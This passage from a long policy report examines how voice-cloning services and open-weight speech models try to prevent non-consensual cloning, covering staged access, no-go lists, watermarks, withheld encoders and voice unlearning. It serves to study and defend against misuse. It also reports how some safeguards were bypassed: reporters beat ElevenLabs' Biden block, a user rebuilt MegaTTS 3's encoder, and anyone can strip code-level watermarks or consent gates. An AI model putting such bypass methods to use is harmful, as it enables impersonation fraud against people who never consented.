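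Microsoft was less cautious with VibeVoice, another speech model. It published the model in August 2025 and removed the text-to-speech code 11 days later because, according to Microsoft (2025), people were using it in unintended ways. By June 2026 Microsoft was selling voice cloning from clips of 5 to 60 seconds to customers it had approved.

### How OpenAI opened Voice Engine in stages

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and spent almost four years widening access to voices made with it and its successors.

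| Date | What OpenAI offered | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Spoken conversation in ChatGPT, in the voices of hired actors | ChatGPT users |
| November 2023 | Six preset voices, also from actors | Developers |
| March 2024 | Clones from a 15-second recording | A small group of partners |
| December 2025 | Clones from a recording | Eligible customers |
| October 2026 | New voices from a written description | All customers of its programming interface (API) |

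The first two stages carried little risk of unauthorised cloning because customers used preset voices and could not choose whom to clone. OpenAI therefore needed consent only from the actors it had hired.

The partners in OpenAI's March 2024 preview included Age of Learning, an education company; Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers; and Livox, which makes a communication app for people who can't speak. OpenAI required them to get explicit and informed consent from each speaker and to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. It also barred them from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI therefore knew every organisation making clones, but a patient could get a voice only through one of them.

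A commentator for GZERO Media objected that OpenAI didn't need a limited test to learn the risks, because criminals were already imitating children's voices to get money from their parents. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's stated reason, since the robocall in President Biden's voice had gone out two months earlier and other companies were selling clones for a few dollars. But a small preview can still show whether the safeguards work and what the legitimate uses are, which news reports about fraud can't.

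OpenAI said that any broad release of voice cloning should come with checks that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and with a no-go list that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. The Decoder reported that a year later, developers could still use only OpenAI's preset voices. In December 2025 OpenAI opened cloning to "eligible customers", who have to apply through the sales team. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, justified this limit as a way to ensure safe use.

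OpenAI now requires a consent recording, which partly meets the company's first condition. Its developer guide does not mention a no-go list for recorded voices. The eligibility review makes such a list less necessary, since a known business would risk its account and reputation by cloning a president, but an employee of an approved customer could still do it.

OpenAI also limits each organisation to 20 voices from recordings. A speech clinic that restored the voices of 30 patients a year would reach that limit in eight months. The limit restrains gangs that phone parents in their children's voices, because they need a new clone for every family, but it does not stop a political impostor who needs only one.

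ChatGPT has far more users than the API and much stricter voice rules. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. It speaks to them only in predefined voices. OpenAI also tested whether it could get its voice model to imitate people, and its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with the company's policy on cloning and impersonation by default. Few ChatGPT users lose anything by being limited to predefined voices, since they want a conversation and don't need a particular person's voice.

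### Making customers apply

Microsoft has used an application process for longer than OpenAI. In 2021 it made Custom Neural Voice, which builds a synthetic voice from recordings, "generally available". Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* explains that this meant the service was ready for commercial use, not that the public could use it. Customers had to apply and be approved, and their contracts required them to disclose that the voice was synthetic. Microsoft later made existing customers register too, and told them that they would lose access after 30 June 2023 without its approval.

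The wait is fairly short and should be manageable for a company planning a product. Microsoft told applicants to allow ten business days. In May 2026 Srilakshmi C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, said approval and setup typically take one to two weeks, and sometimes longer.

Eligibility is a bigger obstacle. Microsoft asks whether applicants are "managed customers", who work with one of its account teams, and says in its published answers that it isn't accepting requests to become one. A two-person charity that records the voices of people with motor neurone disease could have excellent consent records but no account team. A fairer rule would let small applicants qualify by showing their consent records.

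An approved customer must also use the model only for an approved purpose. Microsoft's personal voice feature clones a voice from a short clip. People can try a demonstration after registering, but Microsoft restricts the API to eligible customers and approved uses.

Microsoft now uses the same process for MAI-Voice-2, its newer speech model. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* states that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible". According to the *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*, the customer applies for access and, once approved, uploads the speaker's recorded consent together with the clip to copy. These are good safeguards, but the claim is too strong, because a dishonest employee of an approved customer could upload a forged consent recording, which Microsoft would have to detect.

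### Checking identity and payment

Services that sell to the general public can't interview every customer, so they have to rely on checks that take less work. ElevenLabs considered several after users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, misused its test version in early 2023. One user posted a clip that sounded like the actor Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* lists the options as payment details, full identification, or a manual check of every cloning request.

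When Consumer Reports tested ElevenLabs two years later, it only had to pay $5 and tick a box to make an instant clone. Payment was therefore the main barrier to cloning from short clips. But a thief can pay with a stolen card, and some honest people, including many teenagers, have no card.

A government identity document gives stronger evidence of who the customer is than a payment card does. Collecting these documents also leaves the service holding thousands of passport scans, which criminals would like to steal. Neither an identity document nor a payment card shows that the subject agreed. Both make the customer easier to find afterwards, which deters people who have something to lose.

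Manually reviewing 100,000 requests at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly nine people. That looks affordable for a company that investors valued at $1.1 billion in January 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A service with tens of millions of requests would need hundreds or thousands of reviewers, so it would have to limit manual checks to the riskier ones.

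### How no-go lists score a match

A no-go list applies speaker matching to many reference voices at once. In the simplest design, the software compares each uploaded clip with every voice on the list and blocks cloning if the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold.

The length of the list affects how strict that threshold has to be. Suppose the software wrongly matches a stranger to a listed voice once in 1,000 comparisons. If there are $N$ people on the list and the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent clip matches at least one of them is

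$$1 - 0.999^N$$

With 500 people on the list, the service would refuse 39% of innocent customers. To bring that down to 1%, false matches would have to fall to about one in 50,000 comparisons, or one in 500,000 with 5,000 people on the list. The service can reduce false matches by requiring a closer match, but it then misses more real clips of the listed people, especially noisy ones. Adding names therefore means either refusing more innocent customers or protecting the people already on the list less reliably.

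Most customers wrongly refused because of a blocklist will be people who sound like someone famous. Stephen Carter, who sang like Tom Waits for a Doritos commercial, might be unable to clone his own singing voice, and a professional impressionist might have the same problem. These customers need a way to reach a human reviewer, who can confirm on a video call that the voice is theirs.

### Who is on the list

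In February 2024, after the New Hampshire robocall, ElevenLabs changed its policy on impersonating public figures, according to GZERO Media. An earlier version of its help page described the no-go list as covering political figures, including those in "presidential elections in the US and UK" [sic]. The current version, *What are No-Go Voices?*, describes the list as covering "prominent public figures" in general. If the software detects a listed voice, ElevenLabs blocks the clone. Depending on the violation, it may also warn the customer, ban the account or cooperate with the authorities.

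404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes an early test. For an introductory price of $1 a month and with about a minute of audio, its reporters got around the block and made a clone of Biden's voice that would say anything they typed. They could do the same with the singer Taylor Swift. The test used only a few voices, and ElevenLabs has since changed its policy, so it doesn't give a failure rate for today's block list.

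ElevenLabs says it is still refining the safeguard and extending it to other languages, which suggests that a listed person may have weaker protection when speaking, say, Portuguese. A company that buys cloning from ElevenLabs would learn more from repeating the 404 Media test a hundred times than from reading the policy. With ElevenLabs' permission, it could run the test on its own account, using clean clips, telephone recordings and clips in several languages.

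A no-go list of prominent public figures protects elections and celebrities, but it will not include most people whose voices are cloned for fraud. A criminal may clone the voice of a son or daughter to get money from a family, or that of a finance director to get money from a company. People who are not on the list depend on the consent check for protection.

A service must decide whether listed people can ever consent to being cloned. Microsoft's 2021 code of conduct banned the simulation of politicians and government officials "even with their consent", according to iStart's *Digital speech gets neural overhaul*. Such a ban is simple to enforce, and voters might reasonably prefer it, but it would also stop a legislator who lost her voice to illness from using a clone of it to speak in debates. A service that makes exceptions should call the politician's office on a number it found independently,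 and not rely on anything the customer sends.

A list also creates voiceprints of people who may not have agreed to them, which is a legal risk in Illinois.

### Limits on what a clone may read

A service can let a customer make a clone but restrict what it says. Microsoft does this for its personal voice feature. Outside dubbing, the customer has to define what the voice says, and the voice may not read text that users write or other open-ended content. The output has to stay inside the customer's application, so users can't publish or share it. Microsoft's examples are voice assistants in smart devices and characters in games. Microsoft allows wider use for dubbing films and television if the customer keeps sole control of the voice and the output.

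These limits block the most obvious frauds. A player who clones a friend's voice for a game character can't make it ask the friend's mother for money, because the game's developer decides the lines. A political consultant can't type a message for a cloned voice to read to voters. But the limits also shut out communication aids, because a patient who has lost her speech needs a voice that will read whatever she types, including on the phone.

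The alternative is to scan each script for signs of fraud. Software could easily have flagged Kramer's script, in which a clone of the president told Democrats to save their votes for November. It would do worse with a script in which a frightened daughter asks for money, because the same words could be a scam or a scene from a radio play. A flagged script is therefore a good reason to review the customer's account, but not to close it automatically.

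### Tracing a clip to an account

After a harmful clip spreads, a hosted service can do something that the publisher of a downloadable model can't. It can find the customer who made it. The work takes several steps:

1. Someone obtains a recording of the clip.
2. A watermark in the recording identifies the company whose software generated it.
3. The company searches its logs for speech with the same words at about the right time.
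4. The log entry gives the account, and the account gives whatever name, card or document the company collected.

Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to audio from ChatGPT and its API, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can upload a file to a public checker, which OpenAI says reports whether it finds SynthID or C2PA metadata (a signed label attached to a file).

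OpenAI's detector doesn't name the account behind a clip. This protects honest customers who publish anonymously, but a victim then needs OpenAI or the police to identify the account holder. A result with no signal also proves little, because the clip could come from another company's model or an edit could have destroyed the mark. According to the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) guide to such tools, the detector doesn't yet accept video. Someone who answers a live call also has no file to upload unless they recorded it.

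The watermark is more reliable on a hosted service than in published code because the company adds it before the customer receives the audio, while anyone running the code can remove that step.

Logs can have gaps too. Some of OpenAI's business customers use Zero Data Retention, which limits what the company stores. OpenAI doesn't allow this for creating voices, so it keeps a record of every voice, but speech generated with GPT-Live is eligible. If a customer with Zero Data Retention made a harmful clip, the watermark would point to OpenAI, but OpenAI might have no stored copy of the speech. A hospital has good reasons to want its patients' conversations deleted, but a service could still keep a short fingerprint of each clip, without the words, to allow a match later.

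The New Hampshire robocall shows some limits of tracing a clip to an account. Within six days of the calls, an unnamed person had told Fortune that the clip had been traced to its creator and that ElevenLabs had suspended the account. That was quick, but thousands of people had already heard the message. The account could lead only to the acquaintance who made the clip for Kramer, and investigators needed the emails between them to reach Kramer, who had ordered it. Suspension is also a trivial punishment when an account costs a few dollars, unless the service can recognise the same person when they open another.

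### Voices made from a description

On 16 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI began letting every API customer create a voice from a description, such as a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch and an American accent. OpenAI requires no eligibility review for these voices, which are not made from a recording of anyone. ElevenLabs has a similar feature, and its *What are Default voices?* also lists a tool for changing the tone and style of an existing voice.

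A voice generated from a description can still sound like a real person. This might be a coincidence, since there are billions of speakers and a generator trained on human speech will produce voices within the human range. A user could also do it deliberately, by describing a famous broadcaster's accent, rasp and pace without giving the name, then generating voices until one is close enough. Speaker-matching software could compare each result with the broadcaster's real voice.

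Suppose that one in 500 voices generated from a careful description would fool listeners. A user who made 1,000 voices would have an 86% chance of getting at least one that did, and a user who made 100 would have an 18% chance. OpenAI limits each organisation to 100 described voices, including any that the organisation's customers create. The limit makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed, but a user could improve the odds by refining the description after each attempt, or get more attempts by using several accounts.

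OpenAI otherwise relies on rules. Its guide bans requests to imitate named people or fictional characters, and requests for children's voices. Its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, forbid using the feature to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. They also exclude the feature from OpenAI's promise to cover customers' legal costs if someone sues over the output. The guide warns that other customers may generate similar voices.

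The customer therefore carries most of the risk of an accidental resemblance. If a shop in New York advertised with a voice generated from a written description, and listeners recognised it as a local newsreader's, the newsreader could sue for ordinary damages under section 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, even if the shop hadn't noticed the resemblance. The shop would be in a better position in California, where the Midler rule requires deliberate imitation. OpenAI returns the original description with each new voice, and a customer should keep it. A description such as "A calm voice for a support line" would be useful evidence that nobody was trying to imitate the newsreader.

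Services could also enforce their rules with software. A filter can reject descriptions that contain a famous name, and a second check can compare the finished voice with the no-go list before the customer hears it, which catches users who left the name out. The service should repeat the second check whenever a customer modifies a voice, because a few small changes could turn an acceptable voice into a listed one. These checks wouldn't protect people who aren't on the list, such as a local newsreader, but a stranger would find it hard to reproduce a private person's voice from a description alone.

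### Matching the controls to the use

Access rules work better if they depend on the use as well as the customer. A false consent does more damage when the clone can say anything, and when it can reach thousands of people before anyone notices. OpenAI opened outgoing phone calls through GPT-Live to all organisations on 2 November 2026, so a voice can quickly reach more people even if the voice doesn't change. The table shows one way to divide the uses.

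| Use | Harm if something goes wrong | Who gets access | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ready-made voice from a hired actor | Low | Anyone | Signed consent on file, watermark |
| A voice from a written description | Usually low | Anyone with an account | Name filter, screening of the finished voice, a cap on new voices |
| The customer's own voice | Moderate | Anyone with a payment method | Cloning only from a live consent recording |
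| A hired narrator reading fixed scripts | Moderate | Businesses that have proved who they are | Consent recording, signed agreement, limits on scripts |
| A patient who can no longer speak | High, but forgeries are probably rare | Patients, through a clinic or staff review | Evidence from a doctor, with no script limits and no cap |
| A clone that converses live or phones people | High | Applicants whom staff have approved | Consent that covers live speech, limits on calls, stored logs |
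| A politician or other prominent person | Very high | Nobody, unless staff confirm it with the person's office | No-go list, and human review of any exception |
| A stranger's voice from an uploaded file | Very high | Nobody | Refusal |

A company can loosen these rules as it gains experience, but it needs data to do so. It should track the forged consents it finds per 1,000 requests, the complaints per 1,000 clones, and the hours between a complaint and a suspension. It should also count the honest applicants it turns away, since they rarely complain in public. OpenAI said in 2024 that its small-scale tests would inform any wider release. If OpenAI published figures like these, outsiders could judge whether 20 clones per organisation is a sensible limit or whether the speech clinic should have 200.

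## What can be controlled once the weights are public

OpenAI can limit an organisation to 20 cloned voices because every request passes through its servers. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such control, because people run the model on their own computers. The publisher can make choices before release and put safeguards in the files, but users can edit the files.

### The models anyone can download

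Pinggy's *Best Open Source Self-Hosted Text-to-Speech Models in 2026* (2026) ranks downloadable models using listener votes collected by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. For each vote, a listener compares unlabelled clips of two models reading the same text and picks a favourite. The votes produce Elo ratings like those in chess. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

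In August 2026 Breeze TTS 2, a 3-billion-parameter model, became the first downloadable model to outrank ElevenLabs' flagship, Eleven v3, scoring 1,215 points to 1,177 in a contest where each company uses its own built-in voices. A company with better voice actors therefore has an advantage. A separate contest is a better test of cloning, because every model speaks in the same cloned voices. The table gives scores from this second contest where they exist, and takes some of the audio requirements from OCDevel (2025).

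| Model | Reference audio | Score with cloned voices | Licence | Technical safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 (hosted, for comparison) | A clip | 1,120 | Closed | Runs on Cartesia's servers |
| Voxtral TTS (Mistral) | 3 seconds | 1,010 | Non-commercial | The download lacks the speaker encoder |
| Breeze TTS 2 (BreezeBlue) | A clip | 1,002 | Non-commercial | None listed |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | 10–30 seconds | 1,000 | Non-commercial | None listed |
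| Higgs Audio V3 (Boson AI) | A clip | 958 | Non-commercial | None listed |
| Chatterbox (Resemble AI) | 7–10 seconds | 927 | MIT, commercial use allowed | Watermark |
| Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba) | 3 seconds | Not rated | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed | None listed |

Listeners would prefer the sound of Sonic 3.6 to that of Breeze TTS 2 about two-thirds of the time, but a phone line would hide much of the difference. A fraudster cares more about how closely a clone resembles the target's voice. On that measure, Clark and colleagues scored ZONOS3-Mini, another open-weight model, between two leading hosted services.

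Voice-cloning models with public weights can run on ordinary hardware. Breeze TTS 2 needs a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, and several others run on a gaming laptop. Pocket TTS, from the French laboratory Kyutai, has only 100 million parameters, generates speech in real time without a graphics card, and can clone a voice from any audio sample.

### Licences and download forms

Boson AI's licence for Higgs Audio forbids impersonation, fraud, election deception and cloning without consent. A company building a product has reason to obey because Boson could sue it, but a fraudster who is already breaking criminal law does not, and Boson probably wouldn't find out about the misuse.

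A non-commercial clause mainly protects the publisher's income. It doesn't prohibit a pupil from cloning a teacher as a prank, since the pupil isn't selling anything. The MIT and Apache licences permit almost any use and don't mention consent, so a company can follow them and still build a cloning product without a consent check, where the law allows it.

A publisher can also make people accept terms before they download. Kyutai does this for the version of Pocket TTS that clones voices, and offers everyone a version without cloning. But it released the cloning weights under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone redistribute them. OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* is a copy of the English cloning weights, published so that OpenEnsemble's users can install the model "without the upstream access gate". OpenEnsemble repeats Kyutai's ban on cloning without consent, but doesn't require anyone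 to accept it before downloading.

A stricter licence would have made this copy unlawful, and Kyutai could then have asked the hosting site to remove it. The form would still have proved little except that someone had clicked a button.

### Consent gates, watermarks and fingerprints

Hugging Face's consent gate starts the cloning model only after the speaker reads a consent sentence aloud. Anyone can copy and modify the gate, which makes it useful to well-meaning developers. One reader soon added other languages and connected it to a different cloning model. But this openness also lets a dishonest user skip the gate and run the cloning model directly.

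Chatterbox's watermark has a similar weakness. Resemble's published code adds the watermark after the model has generated the speech, so anyone who can edit the code can remove that step. Many people never will, so their clips remain traceable to Chatterbox, but the mark doesn't identify the user because Resemble has no log of what people generate on their own computers.

Building the watermark into the weights would make it harder to remove. A developer can train a model on watermarked speech until the model's own output carries the watermark, so there is no separate watermarking step for users to delete. Users could still try to remove the watermark by training the model further on unmarked speech.

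*TTS-Guard* (2026) provides some evidence on how well marks survive further training. It tests a fingerprint for speech models, meaning an unusual response to particular inputs. The owner sends specially chosen speaker samples to a suspect model and checks whether the output has the expected voice characteristics. The paper also tests an attack that retrains the model to try to remove the fingerprint while keeping its speech quality.

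| Retraining, in hours on one data-centre chip | Fingerprint success rate | Speech quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 4.10 |
| About 8 | 88% | 4.02 |
| About 22 | 80% | 3.86 |
| More than 200 | 46% | 3.01 |

The last row is at chance level, and the speech is much worse. This is encouraging, but it covers only the researchers' own attack, and someone else may find one that takes fewer resources.

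The fingerprint would help against a website that secretly runs a copied model, because an investigator can send the website the special inputs. A publisher whose licence requires consent checks could use it to prove that a site was running the model without them. The fingerprint would not help a father who receives a call in his daughter's cloned voice, because he has at most a recording of the call.

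### Withholding the encoder

Some developers publish a speech model without its encoder, the component that turns a new person's recording into a form the model can use. Without the encoder, the published model can generate speech only in voices the developer has already prepared.

ByteDance withheld part of MegaTTS 3 for security reasons. It supplied prepared files for a set of voices and let academic researchers submit other clips to a queue. Because each new voice had to pass through the company, ByteDance could check consent even though most of the model was public.

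Withholding the MegaTTS 3 encoder did not prevent voice cloning for long. A user called ACoderPassBy produced an unofficial encoder, and a public demonstration, *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, let visitors upload a clip and clone the voice in it. The page asks them to use it responsibly. A withheld encoder is vulnerable to replacement because outsiders can use the published decoder to work out what the encoder has to produce.

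Mistral also left out the encoder when it released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. vLLM's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model, reports that cloning fails with an error and tells users to choose a built-in voice instead. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that Mistral offers custom voices on its own platform. Pinggy recommends Voxtral as the best open model for cloning, but the vLLM guide suggests that the score in the table came from a version the public can't download. Breeze TTS 2 and Fish Audio S2 Pro are the highest-rated models in the table that people can use to clone voices at home.

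NVIDIA went further and removed cloning from its Magpie model, citing "security reasons" in *magpie_tts_multilingual_357m*, which lists five fixed voices. Its separate model, Magpie TTS Zeroshot, clones a voice from a five-second sample. Both companies have a commercial reason to keep cloning out of the free version, but that is not a problem if the paid version checks consent.

None of this prevents ordinary retraining. NVIDIA invites users to train Magpie further on their own data, so someone with enough recordings of one person could probably teach it that voice. That takes more skill than cloning a voice from a five-second clip, and much more audio. The added difficulty helps protect a private person whose only public recording is a short video, but does little for a podcaster with 200 episodes online.

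### What withdrawing VibeVoice achieved

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech model that could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Microsoft said it had built in a hidden watermark and a spoken disclaimer that the audio was AI-generated. People running their own copies could edit the software that came with the model.

On 5 September Microsoft announced that it had removed the text-to-speech code because of uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", but a community backup existed by 4 September. A copy of the code's documentation gives "widespread misuse" as the reason for disabling the installation instructions.

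The model remained available because users uploaded the weights again. Microsoft had released it under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to redistribute copies. One version, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, repackages the larger model for a widely used software library. Microsoft's official project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), still links to the weights of a smaller version, although it marks the demonstration as disabled.

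Microsoft's withdrawal of the tool removed the official instructions and probably put off some casual users. Microsoft also stopped helping people use a tool that it knew they were misusing. But it published no figures on misuse before or after, so nobody can say how much harm the withdrawal prevented. Its next open speech model, released in December 2025, was smaller and came with voices that Microsoft had prepared.

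The episode suggests that 11 days is too long to wait before testing for misuse. A hosted preview of the same length would have revealed the same problem, and Microsoft could have switched the preview off.

### Making a model forget a voice

Researchers have tried to change the weights so that a model can still clone most people but not certain named ones. This takes more than deleting those people's recordings from the training data, because a cloning model can copy people who were not in that data.

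Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained a version of Meta's Voicebox on about 50,000 hours of English audiobooks. They then retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers, and it cloned those ten almost as well as before.

Their own method, teacher-guided unlearning, uses the original model as a teacher:

1. The teacher receives only a text, with no reference voice, and reads it in a random voice.
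2. The model being changed receives the same text along with a clip of one of the ten speakers.
3. Training pushes the second model to match the teacher's random voice and ignore the clip.
4. The rest of the training uses other speakers, whom the model must still copy accurately.

The target voice is random so that nobody can reverse the conversion. If the model always raised the speaker's pitch, for example, a user could lower it again.

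The table shows how closely the output resembled the reference speaker, measured by cosine similarity. For comparison, two genuine recordings of the same person averaged 0.66, and recordings of two different people averaged 0.09.

| Version of the model | The ten removed speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
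| After teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |
| Then retrained on 15 minutes of each removed speaker | 0.735 | 0.303 |
| Then retrained on 1 minute of each removed speaker | 0.162 | 0.226 |

Unlearning worked well before anyone attacked it. Listeners rated likeness to the ten removed speakers at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44. People who sounded like one of the ten could still clone their own voices, whereas a no-go list tends to block them. The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data.

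The fourth row shows that retraining with 15 minutes of audio per speaker brought the voices back at full strength. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't true recovery, because the retrained model had lost much of its ability to copy anyone else. That does little to help the removed speaker, whose voice is what the attacker wanted. Their better argument is that someone with that much audio could train a different model anyway.

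The result for one minute is more reassuring, because many private people have only a minute or so of speech online. But the researchers ran that attack for less than half as many training steps as the other, and both attacks used only recordings of the removed speakers. An attacker who trained for longer or included other voices might do better.

A later test on another model gave less encouraging results. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, rebuilt the method on F5-TTS. Training took 430 hours on two graphics cards and reduced likeness to the removed speakers only from 0.657 to 0.510. It also made clones of other people worse. The two studies used different base models and data, so neither refutes the other. Lee and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and they state that the older one can't handle people outside the training data, although Kim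 and colleagues had reported that it could.

The rival method needs no training. As the model generates speech, the software compares the model's internal signals for the blocked speaker with the average for 30 other people, then subtracts what makes that speaker distinctive. Likeness fell to 0.477 for people in the training data and 0.488 for people outside it, so the clones kept much of the resemblance. A hosted service could block another speaker this way in minutes. The publisher of an open-weight model gains little, because users can remove the code that does the subtraction.

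In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) make this objection to every method that works outside the weights. They also tested a simple filter that swaps in another voice when the reference clip resembles someone on a list. With 15 people on the list, the filter hardly distinguished them from everyone else. Likeness fell from 0.90 to 0.64 for listed people and from 0.89 to 0.68 for unlisted people.

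Changing the weights worked better and effectively suppressed up to 15 speakers. With 100, some identities still leaked. A model might avoid the voice in the clip but produce one close to that of another speaker it was supposed to suppress.

Even an opt-out that worked perfectly would protect only people who asked before the release and supplied recordings. Everyone else could still be cloned without consent. Protecting anyone who asked later would require a new version of the model, and users could keep the old one.

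### Files trained on one person's face

A general cloning model doesn't target anyone in particular, but each of the add-on files that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai and Hugging Face is trained to reproduce a specific subject. A hosting site can therefore judge a file without waiting to see how people use it, particularly when the title includes a woman's name.

The files counted in the 2025 study worked with two families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Many uploaders indicated that they intended the files for making sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues note that the files broke the hosting sites' terms, which had little effect without enforcement.

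In May 2025, Civitai banned models and images depicting real people after payment companies pressured it. Users started moving the files. In July, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people previously on Civitai.

The ban probably still reduced the supply. The reported number is much smaller than the almost 35,000 in the study, although the two counts used different methods and other copies may have moved to places where nobody was counting. Files also became harder to find for people who were only browsing. But a more determined person can train a new one in minutes, so removing files protects celebrities' faces less than it might seem, and it doesn't stop a former partner from training a new file at home.

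### The arguments over open release

Privacy is one of the best reasons to publish a cloning model. A hospital could clone a patient's voice without sending her recordings to another company, and what she says through the clone would stay on her own device. Publishing the model would also reduce the biometric privacy risks of storing voiceprints centrally.

Depending on a company is a serious problem for people who speak through a cloned voice. OpenAI closed Sora within seven months of launching it, and a voice service could close just as suddenly. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, and it doesn't limit scripts as Microsoft's personal voice feature does.

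Running a model locally is also cheaper. A patient who generates 5,000 words a day, or roughly 30,000 characters, would pay about $1,100 a year for Eleven v3 at the $100 per million characters that Pinggy quotes. On a computer she already owns, she would pay only for the electricity.

Researchers need open models too, because they train detectors of fake speech on the output of many generators. Kyutai, which collects donated voices for an open dataset, argues in its *Terms of Use* that free access is the best way to share knowledge and let anyone build useful tools.

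In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc made the related argument to ByteDance that publishing the encoder would let the community find and fix vulnerabilities. This works for ordinary software, where developers can correct the mistakes that outsiders find. But an encoder that clones a stranger's voice is working properly, so there is nothing to fix. Outsiders might find better ways to detect the clones, though they can do much of that work with other open models.

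The main argument against releasing weights is that release is permanent. The operator of a hosted service can fix a flaw in its consent check for every customer the same day. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch. The publisher also can't confirm that the people being cloned consented, and has no record of who made a harmful clip.

Withdrawing consent has the same limit. Kyutai tells voice donors that it will delete a voice on request by updating every open dataset it released, but this doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded. Kyutai warns donors that "we cannot control how others might use the data".

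The patient needs a model that runs on her own device and speaks in her voice, which doesn't require a model that can copy anyone from three seconds of audio. A clinic could check her consent, build the clone and give her a speech model that produces only that voice. This would preserve most of the benefits for her if someone paid the clinic, but it would not help researchers who need to study cloning itself.

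### What one more model adds

A publisher deciding on a release in late 2026 can reasonably point out that fraudsters already have Chatterbox and Qwen3-TTS. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. Kim and colleagues reason similarly that an attacker with plenty of audio could use another model.

Releasing another typical English cloning model now seems to add little risk. Breeze TTS 2 leads Chatterbox by 75 points in the contest with cloned voices, so listeners would prefer it about 61% of the time. But a frightened parent on the phone has no second clip to compare, so a model that was good enough to fool them last year could still fool them now.

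A model can add much more risk if it makes something newly possible. Boson AI reports that Higgs Audio makes fewer than five word errors per hundred in roughly 85 languages. If no other downloadable model can clone voices convincingly in one of those languages, the release exposes its speakers to a kind of fraud that was previously difficult. A model that runs on a cheap phone, or needs one second of audio instead of ten, could also expose new victims or enable new offenders. An average quality score would not show these added risks.

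VibeVoice is a difficult case for the marginal-risk argument. Other cloning models were available in August 2025, but people still misused VibeVoice widely enough for Microsoft to withdraw it. Its ability to generate long conversations might have allowed new kinds of abuse. Or people who would have misused another model might have chosen the newest one, in which case the release added little harm. Microsoft hasn't described the misuse in enough detail to tell.

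The marginal risk argument also has a problem when every publisher uses it. Between July and August 2026, the rating gap between the best hosted model and the best open one fell from 118 points to 68. Each publisher may be right that its model is only slightly better than the last, yet together they have made convincing clones free. A publisher that takes marginal risk seriously should therefore compare its model with what was available a year or two earlier, as well as with last month's release.

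I think the argument justifies publishing another model of ordinary ability, but only with care. Before release, a developer could have testers attempt the same frauds with its model and with the best model already available for download, in every language the new model supports. If the new model enables frauds that the existing one doesn't, the developer should offer cloning only through its own servers. If they perform alike, withholding the new model would deprive patients and researchers of some benefit and hardly hinder fraudsters.

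### Controls outside the model

Several companies still stand between a downloaded model and the person it could harm.

**Hosting sites.** Most people find models through a few websites, which can act before anyone complains. The demonstration with the unofficial MegaTTS 3 encoder ran on Hugging Face's hosting service. Hugging Face could require demonstrations on its servers to use its published consent gate, since visitors can't edit the code there. It could also compare files to find exact copies of restricted weights, and require the original publisher's download form for them. Users could move to other sites, but most casual users wouldn't.

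**App stores.** Installing a speech model still puts off people who don't use a command line. An app removes that obstacle, but Apple and Google review apps before listing them and could refuse any that clone a voice from an uploaded file without a consent check. The rule would not affect websites, or Android apps that people install from outside the store.

**Payment firms.** Civitai's ban shows that card companies can change what a site allows in practice when its own written rules have failed to. They have no such power over sites that offer free downloads and take no payments. Payment firms are also poor judges of what should be legal. They may cut off lawful adult material or satire along with the abuse, and the people affected usually have no way to appeal.

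**Phone networks.** A phone company can't easily tell whether a voice is synthetic, but it can see who is placing calls and how many. Lingo Telecom, which carried the New Hampshire robocalls, agreed in 2024 to pay the FCC a $1 million penalty. Caller identity checks work the same way whether the clone was made with a hosted service or on a laptop. They help much less against a single call to a family from an ordinary prepaid phone, which looks like any other call.

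## How laws can require proof of consent

Hosting sites, app stores and payment firms can refuse to deal with cloning tools that don't check for consent, but this is mostly voluntary. Lawmakers have tried several ways to protect people whose voices and faces are cloned, but hardly any of these approaches require a service to check for consent before it makes a clone.

| Approach | Who it binds | When it applies | Example | Check required before cloning |
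|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for publishing | Whoever makes the clone public | After publication | Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the NO FAKES bill | None |
| Tool liability | Whoever supplies a product aimed at unauthorised clones | While the product is on offer | The same two | None |
| Duty on the service | The cloning service and the suppliers of its technology | Before the customer makes the clone | China's deep synthesis rules | The service must prompt the customer to get consent |
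| Labelling | Developers of generators, and organisations that publish deepfakes | At generation and publication | Article 50 of the EU AI Act | None |
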